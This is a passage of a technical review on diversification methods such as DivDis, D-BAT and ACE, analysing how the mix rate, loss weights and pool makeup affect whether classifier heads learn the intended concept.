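D-BAT is most accurate at r = 1 and DivDis-Seq at r = 0.5, as the theory predicts. The differences between these two pools are small, at 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis-Seq, but they are several times larger than the standard deviations. D-BAT at r = 0.5 still achieves about four fifths of its largest gain over r = 0, and DivDis-Seq at r = 1 achieves nine tenths of its own. Even at r = 1, which suits D-BAT perfectly, D-BAT is no more accurate than DivDis-Seq.

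If the pool kept the dataset's very unequal disagreement groups, the correct pair of heads has low mutual information even at r = 1, which may explain why DivDis-Seq loses so little accuracy. Average accuracy over all test images can also stay high despite many errors on a rare group such as blond men. Still, the 30-point drop comes from a small network and artificial images, so it is probably a poor guide to the drop on natural photographs.

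### More heads and other loss weights

Benoit and colleagues varied the number of heads and found no meaningful improvement beyond two. A developer who doesn't know the mix rate therefore probably can't make up for it by training more heads to raise the chance that one matches the intended concept.

They also proved that diversity alone doesn't guarantee a useful head. Take a pool of four images whose intended labels are 1, 1, 1, 1. Seven heads could label them as follows:

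1100, 1010, 1001, 0011, 0101, 0110, 0000

No two of these heads agree on more than two of the four images, so they are as diverse as DivDis requires on a balanced pool. Yet none labels more than two images correctly. The general result uses a construction from error-correcting codes and covers 2N − 1 heads on a pool of N images. It shows that a developer can't rely on adding diverse heads to produce the intended concept. It doesn't show that extra heads must fail, because real networks favor some labelings over others.

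DivDis also became less accurate on Waterbirds-CC, the version of the Waterbirds bird dataset with complete spurious correlation, as Benoit and colleagues raised the number of heads toward 64. They tentatively attribute this to DivDis averaging its diversification loss over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads add very little to the average. They suggest that penalizing the most similar pair might work better.

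The other obvious remedy is to change the loss weight α. In the main experiments, Benoit and colleagues set α to 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis, choosing large values so that the diversification loss would take full effect. They then tried other weights on MNIST-CIFAR and picked the best one for each mix rate, using labeled validation images in which digit and photograph were unrelated. A developer with only an unlabeled pool could not do this. Even with this tuning, D-BAT did best at r = 1 and DivDis at r = 0.5. Larger weights generally gave higher accuracy.

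This makes sense if α changes only how strongly training pushes the heads to disagree, while the formula determines the pattern of disagreement. A low α does little to move D-BAT's second network away from the digit, which already fits every source label. A high α pushes the network away from the digit, but in a balanced pool it also pushes the network to contradict head 1 on zeros with cars, where head 1 is right. Every pool image pushes the network toward the photograph only when r = 1.

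### Six datasets and five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues ran a broader comparison of ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets. Three are artificial and have disagreement groups of equal size: points in a plane, MNIST-CIFAR, and a version of MNIST-FashionMNIST with tops and bottoms. The other three have unequal groups. The size ratio is 4 to 1 in Waterbirds-CC (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), 49 to 1 in CelebA-CC, and about 16 to 1 in Multi-NLI-CC-Binary (sentence pairs).

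They set the mix rate of each pool to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 and kept the ratio between the groups fixed. They trained two heads with three random seeds per configuration, for a total of 18 runs per method at each mix rate. They used ResNet-50, a much larger network than LeNet, for most images and the language model BERT for text. They ran ACE once with a bound of 0.1 and once with a bound of 0.5.

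Their main score also differs from that of Benoit and colleagues. It combines a method's accuracy on the intended and the unintended concept and subtracts the result of ordinary training. Two copies of a background classifier get the background right but many of the birds wrong, so a high score requires one head for each concept. Across the six datasets, the pattern was as follows:

| Method | Where it did best | Where it did worse |
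|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.1 | Ahead of all others at r = 0.1 | Accuracy fell as r rose |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | Ahead of all others at r = 0.5 and above | Poor at r = 0.1 and 0.25 |
| DivDis | Own peak at r = 0.5 | In both directions from the peak |
| D-BAT | Own peak at r = 1 | As r fell, with a low median throughout |

The most informative result for a developer choosing a bound is that ACE with a bound of 0.1 became less accurate as the pool filled with useful examples, even though the bound never exceeded the mix rate. With r = 1 and a batch of 64 images, all 64 are decorrelating, but ACE selects only six or seven. Any feature that separates those few is enough to satisfy the loss, and the heads get no guidance on the rest. A bound therefore lowers accuracy when it is either far below or far above the mix rate.

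### Exceptions on individual datasets

The results for ACE with a bound of 0.5 differ when measured by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four cells a classifier handles worst. On the three datasets with unequal groups, it roughly matched or beat every other method across the mix rates, including those below its bound. This is likely because setting the bound too high mostly causes errors on images where the concepts agree. Classifiers are usually accurate enough on those images that the extra errors don't lower worst-group accuracy, since the worst group is usually one where the concepts disagree. If so, a developer who is more worried about missing real ambiguity than about detecting it falsely has some reason to set the bound high.

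On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis learned the intended concept more accurately than the unintended one, although ordinary training favors the unintended one on both datasets. Nothing in the source labels or the DivDis loss favors either concept, and Daniels and colleagues do not explain the difference. Because of this difference, a score based only on the intended concept, like the one Benoit and colleagues used, makes DivDis look better on these datasets than a score based on both concepts.

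How the bound was divided between the groups also had a large effect on ACE's results. A separate bound for each group worked better on the three balanced datasets, and the aggregated loss on the three unbalanced ones. The main comparison uses the better variant for each kind of dataset. To choose a variant this way, a developer would have to know or guess whether the groups in the pool are about equal in size.

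D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets on which head 1 learns a mixture of the two concepts. A separate experiment supports this explanation. On the original Waterbirds, whose source data include a few birds on mismatched backgrounds, D-BAT's accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. When they used background labels to help head 1 learn the background concept more cleanly, D-BAT's accuracy rose to 89.6%.

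The training schedule may have contributed too. D-BAT needs two complete networks, so Daniels and colleagues gave each one half the batch size and half the epochs (passes through the data). Their total for image datasets was five epochs, while Pagliardini and colleagues had trained D-BAT on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. The two groups used different optimizers, so the epoch counts are hard to compare directly, but D-BAT may have had too little time to learn a harder second concept.

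### How far to trust the comparison

Daniels and colleagues developed ACE, which they describe as "patent pending", and received part of their funding from Aligned AI, the company behind it. They also used test labels to choose which head to score on each concept. This helps every method, but it skips the step in which a person has to choose a head.

The tuning procedure could matter more. Daniels and colleagues chose settings such as the loss weights by the total loss on held-out source and pool data, without any labels from the pool. This is realistic, because a developer may have no such labels, but it suits ACE especially well. In their own analysis, lower total loss corresponded almost perfectly to higher test accuracy for ACE, whereas for DivDis and D-BAT the strength of the relationship depended on the mix rate. For D-BAT, they instead used the source loss to decide which saved version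 of the network to keep.

They also tuned the loss weights only at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, and then used the same weights at 0.1 or 1.0. In early experiments, the best settings had differed little between mix rates. Yet they write that they expect the best weight for D-BAT to depend on the mix rate. D-BAT might have lost less accuracy with a weight suited to each pool.

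ACE's lead over the other methods is therefore less certain than the mix rates at which DivDis and D-BAT peak. Benoit and colleagues, who had no new method to promote, found peaks at the same mix rates using the original code for both methods, smaller networks and much larger loss weights.

### Balanced pools in the 2022 experiments

The benchmark results in the original DivDis and D-BAT papers show little of this sensitivity, mainly because so many of the pools were balanced. Lee and colleagues built the MNIST-CIFAR pool with no correlation between digits and photographs, which gives r = 0.5. They did the same for a harder task with four small pictures in each image, where any two of the four features disagree on about half the pool. For Waterbirds-CC, they removed the exceptions from the source data and used the dataset's original validation images as the pool. Half of each kind of bird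 in these images appears on land and half on water, so r is again 0.5. Results on the square task did hint at the sensitivity. Pagliardini and colleagues found that minimizing mutual information selects the wrong line if the pool contains only decorrelating examples, but they took this as a flaw in the measure, not an effect of the pool.

Pagliardini and colleagues made similar choices. Their pools for the two-part images paired each coat, dress, car or truck with a random zero or one, and for Waterbirds they also used the balanced validation images. The exception was Colored-MNIST, their dataset of colored digits, where each of the ten digits has its own color in the source data but the colors are random in the pool. If all ten colors are equally likely, color and shape agree on only one image in ten, so r is about 0.9. D-BAT reached 90.2% accuracy there, compared with 12.3% for ordinary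 training. This fits the theory, but one dataset with a high mix rate can't show a trend.

Balanced data are a sensible choice for a test. If the background carries no information about the bird, a classifier that relies on the background scores 50%, so the shortcut is easy to see. But drawing the unlabeled pool from the same distribution gives DivDis exactly the mix rate it needs. In deployment, the mix rate depends on where the pool is collected, and most cows photographed by a farm's camera will still be on grass.

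In the DivDis paper, Lee and colleagues plot accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR against a "mix ratio" that describes the labeled source data. At 0, the source data have a complete spurious correlation, and at 1 they have the same distribution as the balanced unlabeled pool. DivDis exceeds 75% accuracy even at 0, where three other methods, including ordinary training, do no better than guessing. As the ratio rises, the labeled data contain more exceptions to the correlation, and the problem becomes an ordinary classification task. The plot shows how DivDis performs with different source data, but it doesn't test the mix rate, because the pool stays balanced throughout.

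### Why D-BAT worked on balanced pools

D-BAT's loss is proper only at r = 1, so it is puzzling that the method beats ordinary training on balanced pools. In experiments by Pagliardini and colleagues, where the pool had the same distribution as the test data and r was 0.5, D-BAT reached 94.8% accuracy on MNIST-FashionMNIST and 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR, compared with 52.9% and 50.0% for ordinary training.

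These results are consistent with those of Benoit and colleagues, because a method can do best at r = 1 and still beat ordinary training by a wide margin at r = 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues did not try r = 1 on these datasets. Accuracy on MNIST-FashionMNIST had little room to improve, but a higher r might well have raised it on MNIST-CIFAR.

The size of the loss weight probably explains much of the rest. In the four-cell calculation, head 2's probability for the right label on an image where the concepts agree was 1 / (1 + α(1 − r)). This gives the following values:

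| Weight α | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 1 |

Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5, which makes head 2 predict the wrong label on agreeing images whenever r is below 0.8. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights of 1 or less. With any of these, head 2 still predicts the right label on agreeing images, while the decorrelating examples push it toward the intended concept.

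Even a tiny weight can have an effect, because D-BAT's loss for a pool image grows without limit as both heads become certain of the same label. Once head 2 fits the source data, the source loss has little influence, and the pool's weak influence can accumulate over hundreds of epochs.

Results on bird photographs show the same pattern. On the original Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues found that a weight of 0.0001 worked best, with D-BAT reaching 88.7%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15 on the same dataset and measured 60.2%. On Waterbirds-CC, Benoit and colleagues tried weights of 0.0001 and 0.1 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large image collection. D-BAT's second head had a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, close to DivDis's 70.5%, even though the pool was balanced and so suited DivDis. These experiments differ in more than the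 weight. D-BAT reached 89.6% with a cleaner first head, which suggests that a weight of 0.15 does little harm if head 1 has learned a single concept, so a small weight may mainly protect head 2 from head 1's mistakes.

Pagliardini and colleagues found such a weight by comparing accuracy on labeled validation images, which for Waterbirds had the same balanced makeup as the test data. Someone who has only the unlabeled pool can't choose a weight this way.

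The four-cell calculation also assumes that head 2 can already tell a car from a truck, whereas a new network has to learn this while the digit predicts every source label. This is probably why Benoit and colleagues got better results with larger weights on MNIST-CIFAR. The calculation also implies that, with the weights Daniels and colleagues used for D-BAT (0.01 to 0.3), head 2 should label the agreeing images correctly at every mix rate they tested, yet D-BAT still got worse as r fell. One likely reason is that few images in the pool give head 2 any information about the intended concept when r is low.

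## Pools with too few decorrelating examples

A pool collected where a classifier will be deployed may resemble the source data so closely that its mix rate r is near 0. At r = 0, the competing concepts agree on the label of every pool input. Lee and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, because their method handles complete spurious correlation in the source data by using a pool in which the correlation is incomplete.

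### When the concepts agree on the whole pool

Two developers could have the same source data and the same pool, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, but one wants an animal classifier and the other a background classifier. Because their data are identical, the same training program with the same random seed gives both the same heads. Labeling pool images can't help them choose a head either, because both developers would label every image the same way.

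The diversification loss can't separate the concepts either, because at r = 0 an animal head paired with a background head has the same loss as two background heads. The heads can lower the loss only by disagreeing on images where the concepts agree, which produces false ambiguity. If they don't disagree on those images, the likely result is missed ambiguity, and the heads would learn one concept each only by luck or because of a quirk of the network.

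When two heads agree on the whole pool, a developer can't tell why. Lee and colleagues note that DivDis won't produce diverse heads if only one function fits the source data. Its objective also doesn't favor diverse heads if several functions fit but the pool never separates them. The difference is harmless as long as deployment inputs resemble the pool, but it matters when they include examples the pool lacked, such as a cow on sand.

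The argument applies only to methods that rely on this pool. Someone who suspects the label could depend on either half of an image can crop the source images and train a classifier on each half, without a pool. Teney and colleagues developed a more general method that trains models to respond to different parts of the source images. When Lee and colleagues tested it on images made of four small pictures, it found several of the four features. After they doubled the images' width and height, it found only the easiest one. On Waterbirds-CC, its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, about the same as an ordinary ensemble's. DivDis with a balanced pool reached 82.4%.

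### How a low mix rate leads to each error

When r is above 0, separating the concepts lowers the diversification loss, but not by much. Suppose both heads start as confident background classifiers and the labels are balanced. The table shows how much the loss falls if one head becomes an animal classifier, as a percentage of the largest fall possible for any pair of heads.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT |
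|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.1% |

The heads can get the rest of the reduction only by disagreeing on ordinary images, where the concepts agree. The outcome depends largely on the loss weight α.

If α is small, the source loss dominates. Both heads learn the background early because it is simple, and then fit every source label. D-BAT's loss pushes head 2 to change its answers on the pool, but the push depends only on the two heads' predictions, so it is equally strong for a cow on grass and a cow on sand if the heads are equally sure of both. At r = 0.01, 99 of every 100 pool images are ordinary, and the source loss counteracts the push on these. The push on the remaining image is toward the animal concept, but it may be too weak for the network to learn the shape of a cow before training ends. If so, the heads stay alike, and both classify the cow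 on sand as a camel.

A larger α strengthens the useful push and the 99 harmful ones by the same factor. If α is large enough, the diversification loss dominates training and head 2 starts to contradict head 1 on ordinary images. Benoit and colleagues saw this when they trained a small network on points in a square. D-BAT's second head misclassified some of its own source data even with r at 0.75 or 0.5.

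Head 2 can avoid that conflict if it can tell pool images from source images, perhaps by the colors that the deployment camera produces. It can then label source images correctly and reverse its answers on the pool. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen pool can introduce a new shortcut, and that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a second feature. A low mix rate gives this shortcut a bigger advantage. At r = 0.01, it makes the heads disagree on every pool image, whereas an animal classifier would disagree with head 1 on only one in a hundred.

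False ambiguity of this kind can also hide the real ambiguity. The images the heads disagree on most would mostly be cows on grass and camels on sand. Labeling them would show that head 1, the background classifier, got nearly all of them right, so the developer would keep it.

### Counting examples in pools and batches

If a fraction r of inputs are decorrelating, the probability that a random pool of n inputs contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so for a 95% chance of getting at least one, a developer needs roughly 30 inputs at r = 0.1, 300 at r = 0.01 and 3,000 at r = 0.001.

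Training uses the pool in batches, and Daniels and colleagues used 64 pool inputs per batch in most of their experiments. The last column of the table assumes two disagreement groups of equal size.

| Mix rate | Batches of 64 with no decorrelating example | Batches of 64 with examples from both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 53% | 7% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 0.1% |

The three methods respond differently to a batch with no decorrelating examples. D-BAT pushes head 2 toward the wrong answer on all 64 images in the batch. But its loss is an average over single images, so the total push over a full pass through the pool is about the same however the images are batched. Larger batches therefore won't solve D-BAT's problem, which is the low rate of decorrelating examples in the pool.

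DivDis estimates mutual information from each batch separately. In a batch with balanced labels and only ordinary images, the correct pair of heads has the highest possible loss, 0.693. One decorrelating image lowers this loss to about 0.61. Two background heads could get the same reduction by disagreeing on one ordinary image, and could bring the loss to zero by disagreeing on 32.

With a bound of 0.1 split evenly, ACE still picks three images for each group from such a batch, and each image gets a wrong pseudo-label for one head.

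When each group has its own bound, ACE rounds the number of images down, so a very low bound can round to zero. With two equal groups and a batch of 64, this happens for any total bound below about 0.03, and the diversification loss then has no effect. At r = 0.01, a developer would need batches of at least 200 for a valid bound to have any effect. The aggregated version, which selects from both groups together, rounds up. It picks at least one image from every batch, although at r = 0.01, 53% of batches of 64 contain no decorrelating example.

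Larger batches therefore help ACE and make DivDis's estimates less noisy. Memory need not limit the batch size. In their language-model experiments, Daniels and colleagues ran the model on a full batch without computing gradients. They then recomputed the outputs for a few inputs at a time with gradients, substituted these for the earlier outputs and calculated the loss for the full batch.

Collecting more images from the same source raises the number of decorrelating examples but not their rate, r. A pool of 1,000 images with r = 0.001 contains one decorrelating example on average, and 37% of such pools contain none. A pool of 100,000 images from the same source would contain about 100, which may be enough to learn from. But 94% of the batches would still contain none, and separating the concepts would still lower the DivDis or D-BAT loss by at most about 1% of the possible reduction. A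 pool can also have a suitable rate but too few examples. With 20 images and r = 0.5, the pool has the right makeup for DivDis, but a network could memorize the ten decorrelating images. More images of the same kind would fix this problem.

### Uneven and one-sided groups

The total mix rate can look adequate while one disagreement group is almost absent. With CelebA-CC's ratio of 49 dark-haired women to one blond man, blond men make up only 0.2% of the pool at r = 0.1, so a developer would need about 1,500 images for a 95% chance of including one. The other unbalanced datasets have the same problem to a lesser degree:

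| Pool at r = 0.1 | Rate of the rarer group | Batches of 64 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 0.05 | 4% |
| Waterbirds-CC | 0.02 | 27% |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | 0.006 | 68% |
| CelebA-CC | 0.002 | 88% |

If a developer splits ACE's bound of 0.1 evenly on CelebA-CC, the program selects three images per batch as blond men, although the average batch contains only 0.13 blond men. At least 96% of these selections must therefore be wrong. The aggregated version avoids most of these errors because it selects seven images per batch, and the average batch contains 6.4 decorrelating examples, nearly all dark-haired women.

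A pool with almost no blond men leaves part of the ambiguity unresolved. A head that answers "blond" only for blond women agrees with the hair-color concept on everyone except blond men. If the pool contains no blond men, the head and the concept are equivalent in Lee and colleagues' sense, and the argument for r = 0 applies to them even though r for hair color against gender may be high. A person could label any number of dark-haired women and still choose a head that gets every blond man wrong.

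This gap does no harm when the missing group can't occur in deployment either, as in measurement tampering. Otherwise the developer needs examples of the missing group, and more images from the other group won't replace them.

### When ACE's bound is too high

When ACE's bound, r̄, exceeds r, ACE runs out of decorrelating examples and also selects ordinary images. A pool of 1,000 images with r = 0.01 contains only 10 decorrelating examples. With a bound of 0.1, ACE selects 100 images, so at least 90 of them are wrong. In general, the share of wrong selections is at least 1 − r/r̄.

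Each wrong selection trains only one head toward a wrong answer. If ACE selects a cow on grass for group (0,1), it trains head 1 to answer "camel", which is wrong, and head 2 to answer "cow", which is correct. But the errors may reinforce themselves. Among ordinary images, ACE is most likely to select difficult ones on which the heads already differ slightly, such as a cow half hidden by tall grass. Training on these images widens the difference, so ACE becomes more likely to select similar images later.

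Daniels and colleagues raise the bound from zero in equal steps, one after each training epoch, which reduces the damage. If r̄ is 0.5 and the true mix rate is 0.25, the bound is valid for the first half of this rise, so the heads can learn to separate the concepts before the program has to select ordinary images.

Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with and without the schedule on all six of their datasets. At low mix rates, the schedule improved results substantially when the final bound was 0.5, but only modestly when it was 0.1. That fits the explanation, because 0.1 was no higher than any mix rate they tested.

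The experiment doesn't show how much the order matters, though, because a run with the schedule also has a lower average bound, which alone should help at low mix rates. A comparison with a constant bound of the same average size would separate the two effects. The schedule is also only a partial remedy, since ACE with a bound of 0.5 did poorly in the main comparison even with the schedule.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

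Aligned AI designed its HappyFaces benchmark for low mix rates. Each image shows a face with a word written on it that may or may not match the expression. The company's post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the scoring. The validation set contains all four combinations of word and expression in equal numbers, and Aligned AI held back a similar test set.

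An algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. The benchmark's first score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right on more than 90% of the test images. Its second score is the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own "extrapolate" method, then unpublished, and with "extrapolate low data", a version tuned for low mix rates. The best results were 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. Aligned AI acknowledges that DivDis was at a disadvantage because the range stops well short of the mix rate that suits it. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform on pools with few mismatched images, but it isn't a general ranking.

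These scores look better than they are, because an algorithm can reach 75% with what Aligned AI calls "mostly random behaviour". Half the validation images are matched, so two classifiers that get every matched image right and guess on the mismatched ones would each score 75%. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would also average 75%, with 100% for the word and 50% for the expression. Neither result requires learning anything from the unlabeled images. If a method makes no errors on matched images, a score of 92.5% means it gets 85% of the mismatched ones right, compared with 50% for guessing. The average score of 90.3% corresponds to about 81% of mismatched images.

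In the comments, one reader pointed out that Waterbirds without its exceptions, in effect Waterbirds-CC, would be an equally hard but more natural test. Another, who was planning a hackathon, wanted to simplify the rules by testing only one mix rate, such as 10%. The reply recommended testing both 10% and 50%.

A commenter named Koen objected that the task looked more like clustering than like coping with unfamiliar data. An algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four clusters and use the labeled data to identify the two matched ones. Labeling one of the remaining clusters happy and the other sad gives the first classifier, and swapping those labels gives the second. Koen didn't expect this method to win, because the clustering step ignores the labeled data. None of the replies addressed the idea directly. The method would probably struggle at the lowest mix rates, where the mismatched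 clusters are tiny. It also assumes that the two classifiers disagree in both directions, since the clusters alone can't rule out a classifier that calls both mismatched groups happy.

Another reader asked how the organizers would stop people from cropping the images to separate the face from the word. The organizers said they would ask people not to, because cropping relies on a person's own knowledge of the features and so counts as cheating. Koen agreed that it would be cheating in a benchmark, but said that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring after deployment, which would help engineers who already know the domain when features unexpectedly stop correlating. Koen accepted this framing. Under it, low mix rates are the normal case, since a monitor is most useful when mismatched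 images first begin to appear. Aligned AI eventually aims for a method that needs only one such image, or even just a prediction of what one would look like.

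## Pools that mix several distribution shifts

A pool collected in deployment usually differs from the source data in several ways. A farm that installs a new camera may also photograph its animals at dusk, from farther away and next to goats. Some of these changes separate the concepts that the source labels leave ambiguous, while others only change how the images look. Experiments that vary a single mix rate mostly avoid this complication because their pools combine the same kinds of pictures in different proportions.

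### One mix rate for each pair of concepts

Suppose that every cow in the source data stands on grass and wears an ear tag, while every camel stands on sand without one. Three concepts fit these labels: animal, background and tag. In the pool, labels are balanced and 10% of the animals stand on the unusual background, but tags occur at random. The three pairs of concepts then have different mix rates:

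| Pair of concepts | Mix rate |
|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.1 |
| Animal and tag | 0.5 |
| Background and tag | 0.5 |

The overall mix rate is 0.55. Daniels and colleagues define this rate as the share of images on which at least two of the three concepts differ. With three concepts and two labels, it is always half the sum of the pair rates, because whenever the concepts differ on an image, two agree and the third differs from both, so exactly two pairs differ.

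DivDis may not produce an animal head even though the overall rate of 0.55 looks ideal for it. Its two heads reach zero mutual information if one learns the tag and the other learns either the animal or the background. Both pairs have the same loss, but simplicity bias favors the background, so the developer may get a tag head and a background head but no animal head. Pairing the animal with the background gives a loss of 0.368, so minimizing the loss favors the other two pairs.

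Lee and colleagues describe the source data and the pool as different mixtures of the same domains. A domain d is a kind of input with its own distribution p_d, and only the weights differ:

source = Σ a_d × p_d

pool = Σ b_d × p_d

Under complete spurious correlation, cows on sand have zero weight in the source data and positive weight in the pool. The same is true of images from a new camera. The formula treats the two alike, although only the cows on sand help show what the labels meant.

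### A head that reverses its answers

As an illustration, suppose that half the pool resembles the source data and half comes from a new camera that gives its images a blue tint. Labels are balanced in both halves. Head 1 is a background classifier. Head 2 copies head 1 on images from the old camera and gives the opposite answer on images from the new one. Their answers form four equally common combinations:

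| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 answers "cow" | (1,1): 1/4 | (1,0): 1/4 |
| Head 1 answers "camel" | (0,0): 1/4 | (0,1): 1/4 |

Each head predicts "cow" half the time, and each pair of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, so every term in the mutual information contains the factor ln[(1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = ln 1 = 0. The mutual information is therefore zero, and so is the label-balance term. Source accuracy is perfect because the source data contain no images from the new camera. The losses are as low as they can be, yet neither head has learned anything about animals. Mutual information penalizes a head for reversing another head's predictions on the whole pool, but not for reversing them on half of it.

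The reversing pair can have a lower loss than the correct pair even if the new camera doesn't supply exactly half the images. If the camera's share is c, the mutual information of the reversing pair is ln 2 − H(c), the same formula as for the correct pair at mix rate r. Whichever of c and r is closer to 0.5 gives the lower loss. With r = 0.1, the correct pair has a loss of 0.368, while a pair in which one head reverses its answers for a camera with only 20% of the images has a loss of 0.193.

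ACE removes this preference but doesn't rule out the reversal. With 1,000 images and a bound of 0.1, it needs 50 images in each disagreement group, and the new camera's half of the pool supplies 250 for each. The reversing pair therefore has zero loss, as does the correct pair if the bound holds. ACE also builds on the heads' early disagreements, which may well be largest on unfamiliar-looking images. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree based on unrelated features as long as they perform well on the source data.

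The two changes can also coincide. Suppose the new camera only photographs cows on sand and camels on grass, while the old one only photographs the usual combinations. If head 2 reverses the background classifier's answers for the new camera, it names the right animal in every pool image, so labeling pool images would not reveal the mistake. But if the new camera later photographed a cow on grass, head 2 would call it a camel.

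For D-BAT, the matching case is a pool that comes entirely from the new camera. Head 2 can then fit every source label and contradict head 1 on every pool image. With 99% confidence in each answer, this solution has a loss of 0.02, compared with 1.97 for an animal classifier at r = 0.5. A smaller weight α slows the reversal but no longer changes the best solution, because the source loss and the diversification loss now apply to images that head 2 can tell apart.

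Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that telling the pool from the source data can be easier than learning another feature. In this example, using the blue tint to tell them apart is easier.

They also tried making small changes to source inputs until two heads disagreed, instead of collecting a pool. This worked for points in a plane but not for deep networks with complex inputs. Such networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that it is usually easy to find one that makes the heads disagree, whatever features they use.

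Recent work on text suggests that networks can often tell datasets apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, and reports that the datasets were trivial to distinguish in every representation tested. One classifier used features extracted from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Holding out one dataset at a time showed that 14 of the 50 features with the most weight were shortcuts, although the number depends on the threshold for calling a feature a shortcut. A developer should probably assume that the heads can recognize the pool, though this doesn't establish whether training makes use of it.

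### When disagreement is meant to show novelty

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) uses an unlabeled set that mixes familiar and new kinds of input to train an ensemble. The models are trained to agree on the familiar inputs and disagree on the new ones, so that disagreement can reveal a new class. The method misses new inputs if the models disagree too little and raises false alarms if they disagree too much.

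Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT for a similar purpose. They trained four networks on five of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, used the other five classes as the pool, and tested the networks on images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. The two had about the same accuracy on the original task, 92% for the ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT.

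When a head reverses its answers for a new camera, the resulting disagreement helps detect unfamiliar images, but it is false ambiguity for someone checking what the labels meant.

Research on estimating a classifier's error uses the disagreement discrepancy, which is how often two classifiers disagree on the pool minus how often they disagree on the source data. *ODD* (2025) adapts this measure to pools that overlap with the source data by discounting disagreement in the overlap. In the camera example, this would discount disagreement on the old camera's images, where false disagreement conflicts with the source labels, but it wouldn't stop head 2 from reversing its answers for the new camera. Such reversals matter less in error estimation, where excess disagreement only makes the estimate more cautious.

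*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) lists D-BAT among the methods based on disagreement discrepancy. It shows that some loss functions used to maximize this discrepancy are inconsistent, meaning that even minimizing the loss perfectly does not guarantee the largest discrepancy. A developer could therefore have a suitable pool and still not get the disagreement described in the theory.

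### D-BAT with pools unlike the test data

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on five datasets with two kinds of pool, one with the same distribution as the test data and one with a deliberately different distribution. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two networks.

| Dataset | D-BAT, pool like test data | D-BAT, pool unlike test data | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 90.2% | 90.1% | 12.3%, then 27.1% |
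| MNIST-FashionMNIST | 94.8% | 89.0% | 52.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 73.3% | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 93.1% | 88.8% | 80.3% |
| Office-Home | 51.1% | 51.7% | 50.4%, then 51.7% |

The largest loss was on MNIST-CIFAR, where the intended label depends on whether a photograph shows a car or a truck. Each image in the unlike pool still had a zero or a one in one half, but the photograph in the other half showed a frog, a cat or something else that was neither a car nor a truck. With this pool, D-BAT kept only about a third of its gain over ordinary training.

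A change in the mix rate can't easily explain this. A car-or-truck classifier must give some answer for a frog, and if the digits are random, that answer will differ from the digit's label about half the time. The mix rate is therefore about 0.5 in both pools. The pools differ in how much head 2 can learn from them about cars and trucks. On a picture of a frog, head 2 can contradict the digit by using fur or color, or by recognizing that the picture shows no vehicle, but none of this helps it tell a car from a truck.

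The same change did much less harm on MNIST-FashionMNIST, where D-BAT kept about 86% of its gain. The intended classes there are coats and dresses, and the unlike pool contained other clothes and accessories. Shirts and pullovers resemble coats, so features that separate them in the pool are more likely to be useful for the intended task.

The effect of a mismatched pool on Colored-MNIST accuracy is unknown. The results seem to show no loss, but those for the matching and mismatched pools come from different tasks. Pagliardini and colleagues made the pool unlike the test data by removing the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test sets and using them, in random colors, as the pool. This reduced the task from ten classes to five, which raised the accuracy of random guessing from 10% to 20%. They didn't test the five-class task with a matching pool.

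Still, 90.1% is far above the 27.1% of ordinary training, and there are good reasons for D-BAT to do well here. Digits 5 to 9 are made of the same kinds of strokes and curves as digits 0 to 4. The shortcut, color, also varies independently of shape. If the color classifier's predictions are spread evenly over the five classes, a shape classifier will match them on only one image in five. The mix rate is then about 0.8, close to the rate D-BAT needs.

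Camelyon17, a more realistic test, contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors. The unlike pool came from a different hospital than the test images. D-BAT kept about two thirds of its gain, so a pool from another hospital can help even if its images look different. If head 2 had reversed head 1's answers, selecting the better of the two would have left accuracy near the 80.3% that ordinary training reached.

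But these figures depend on careful tuning. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six values of α on Camelyon17, and the smallest, 0.000001, worked best. They chose it using labeled images from the same hospital as the unlike pool. A developer without such labels might choose a value at which the heads just learn to recognize the hospital.

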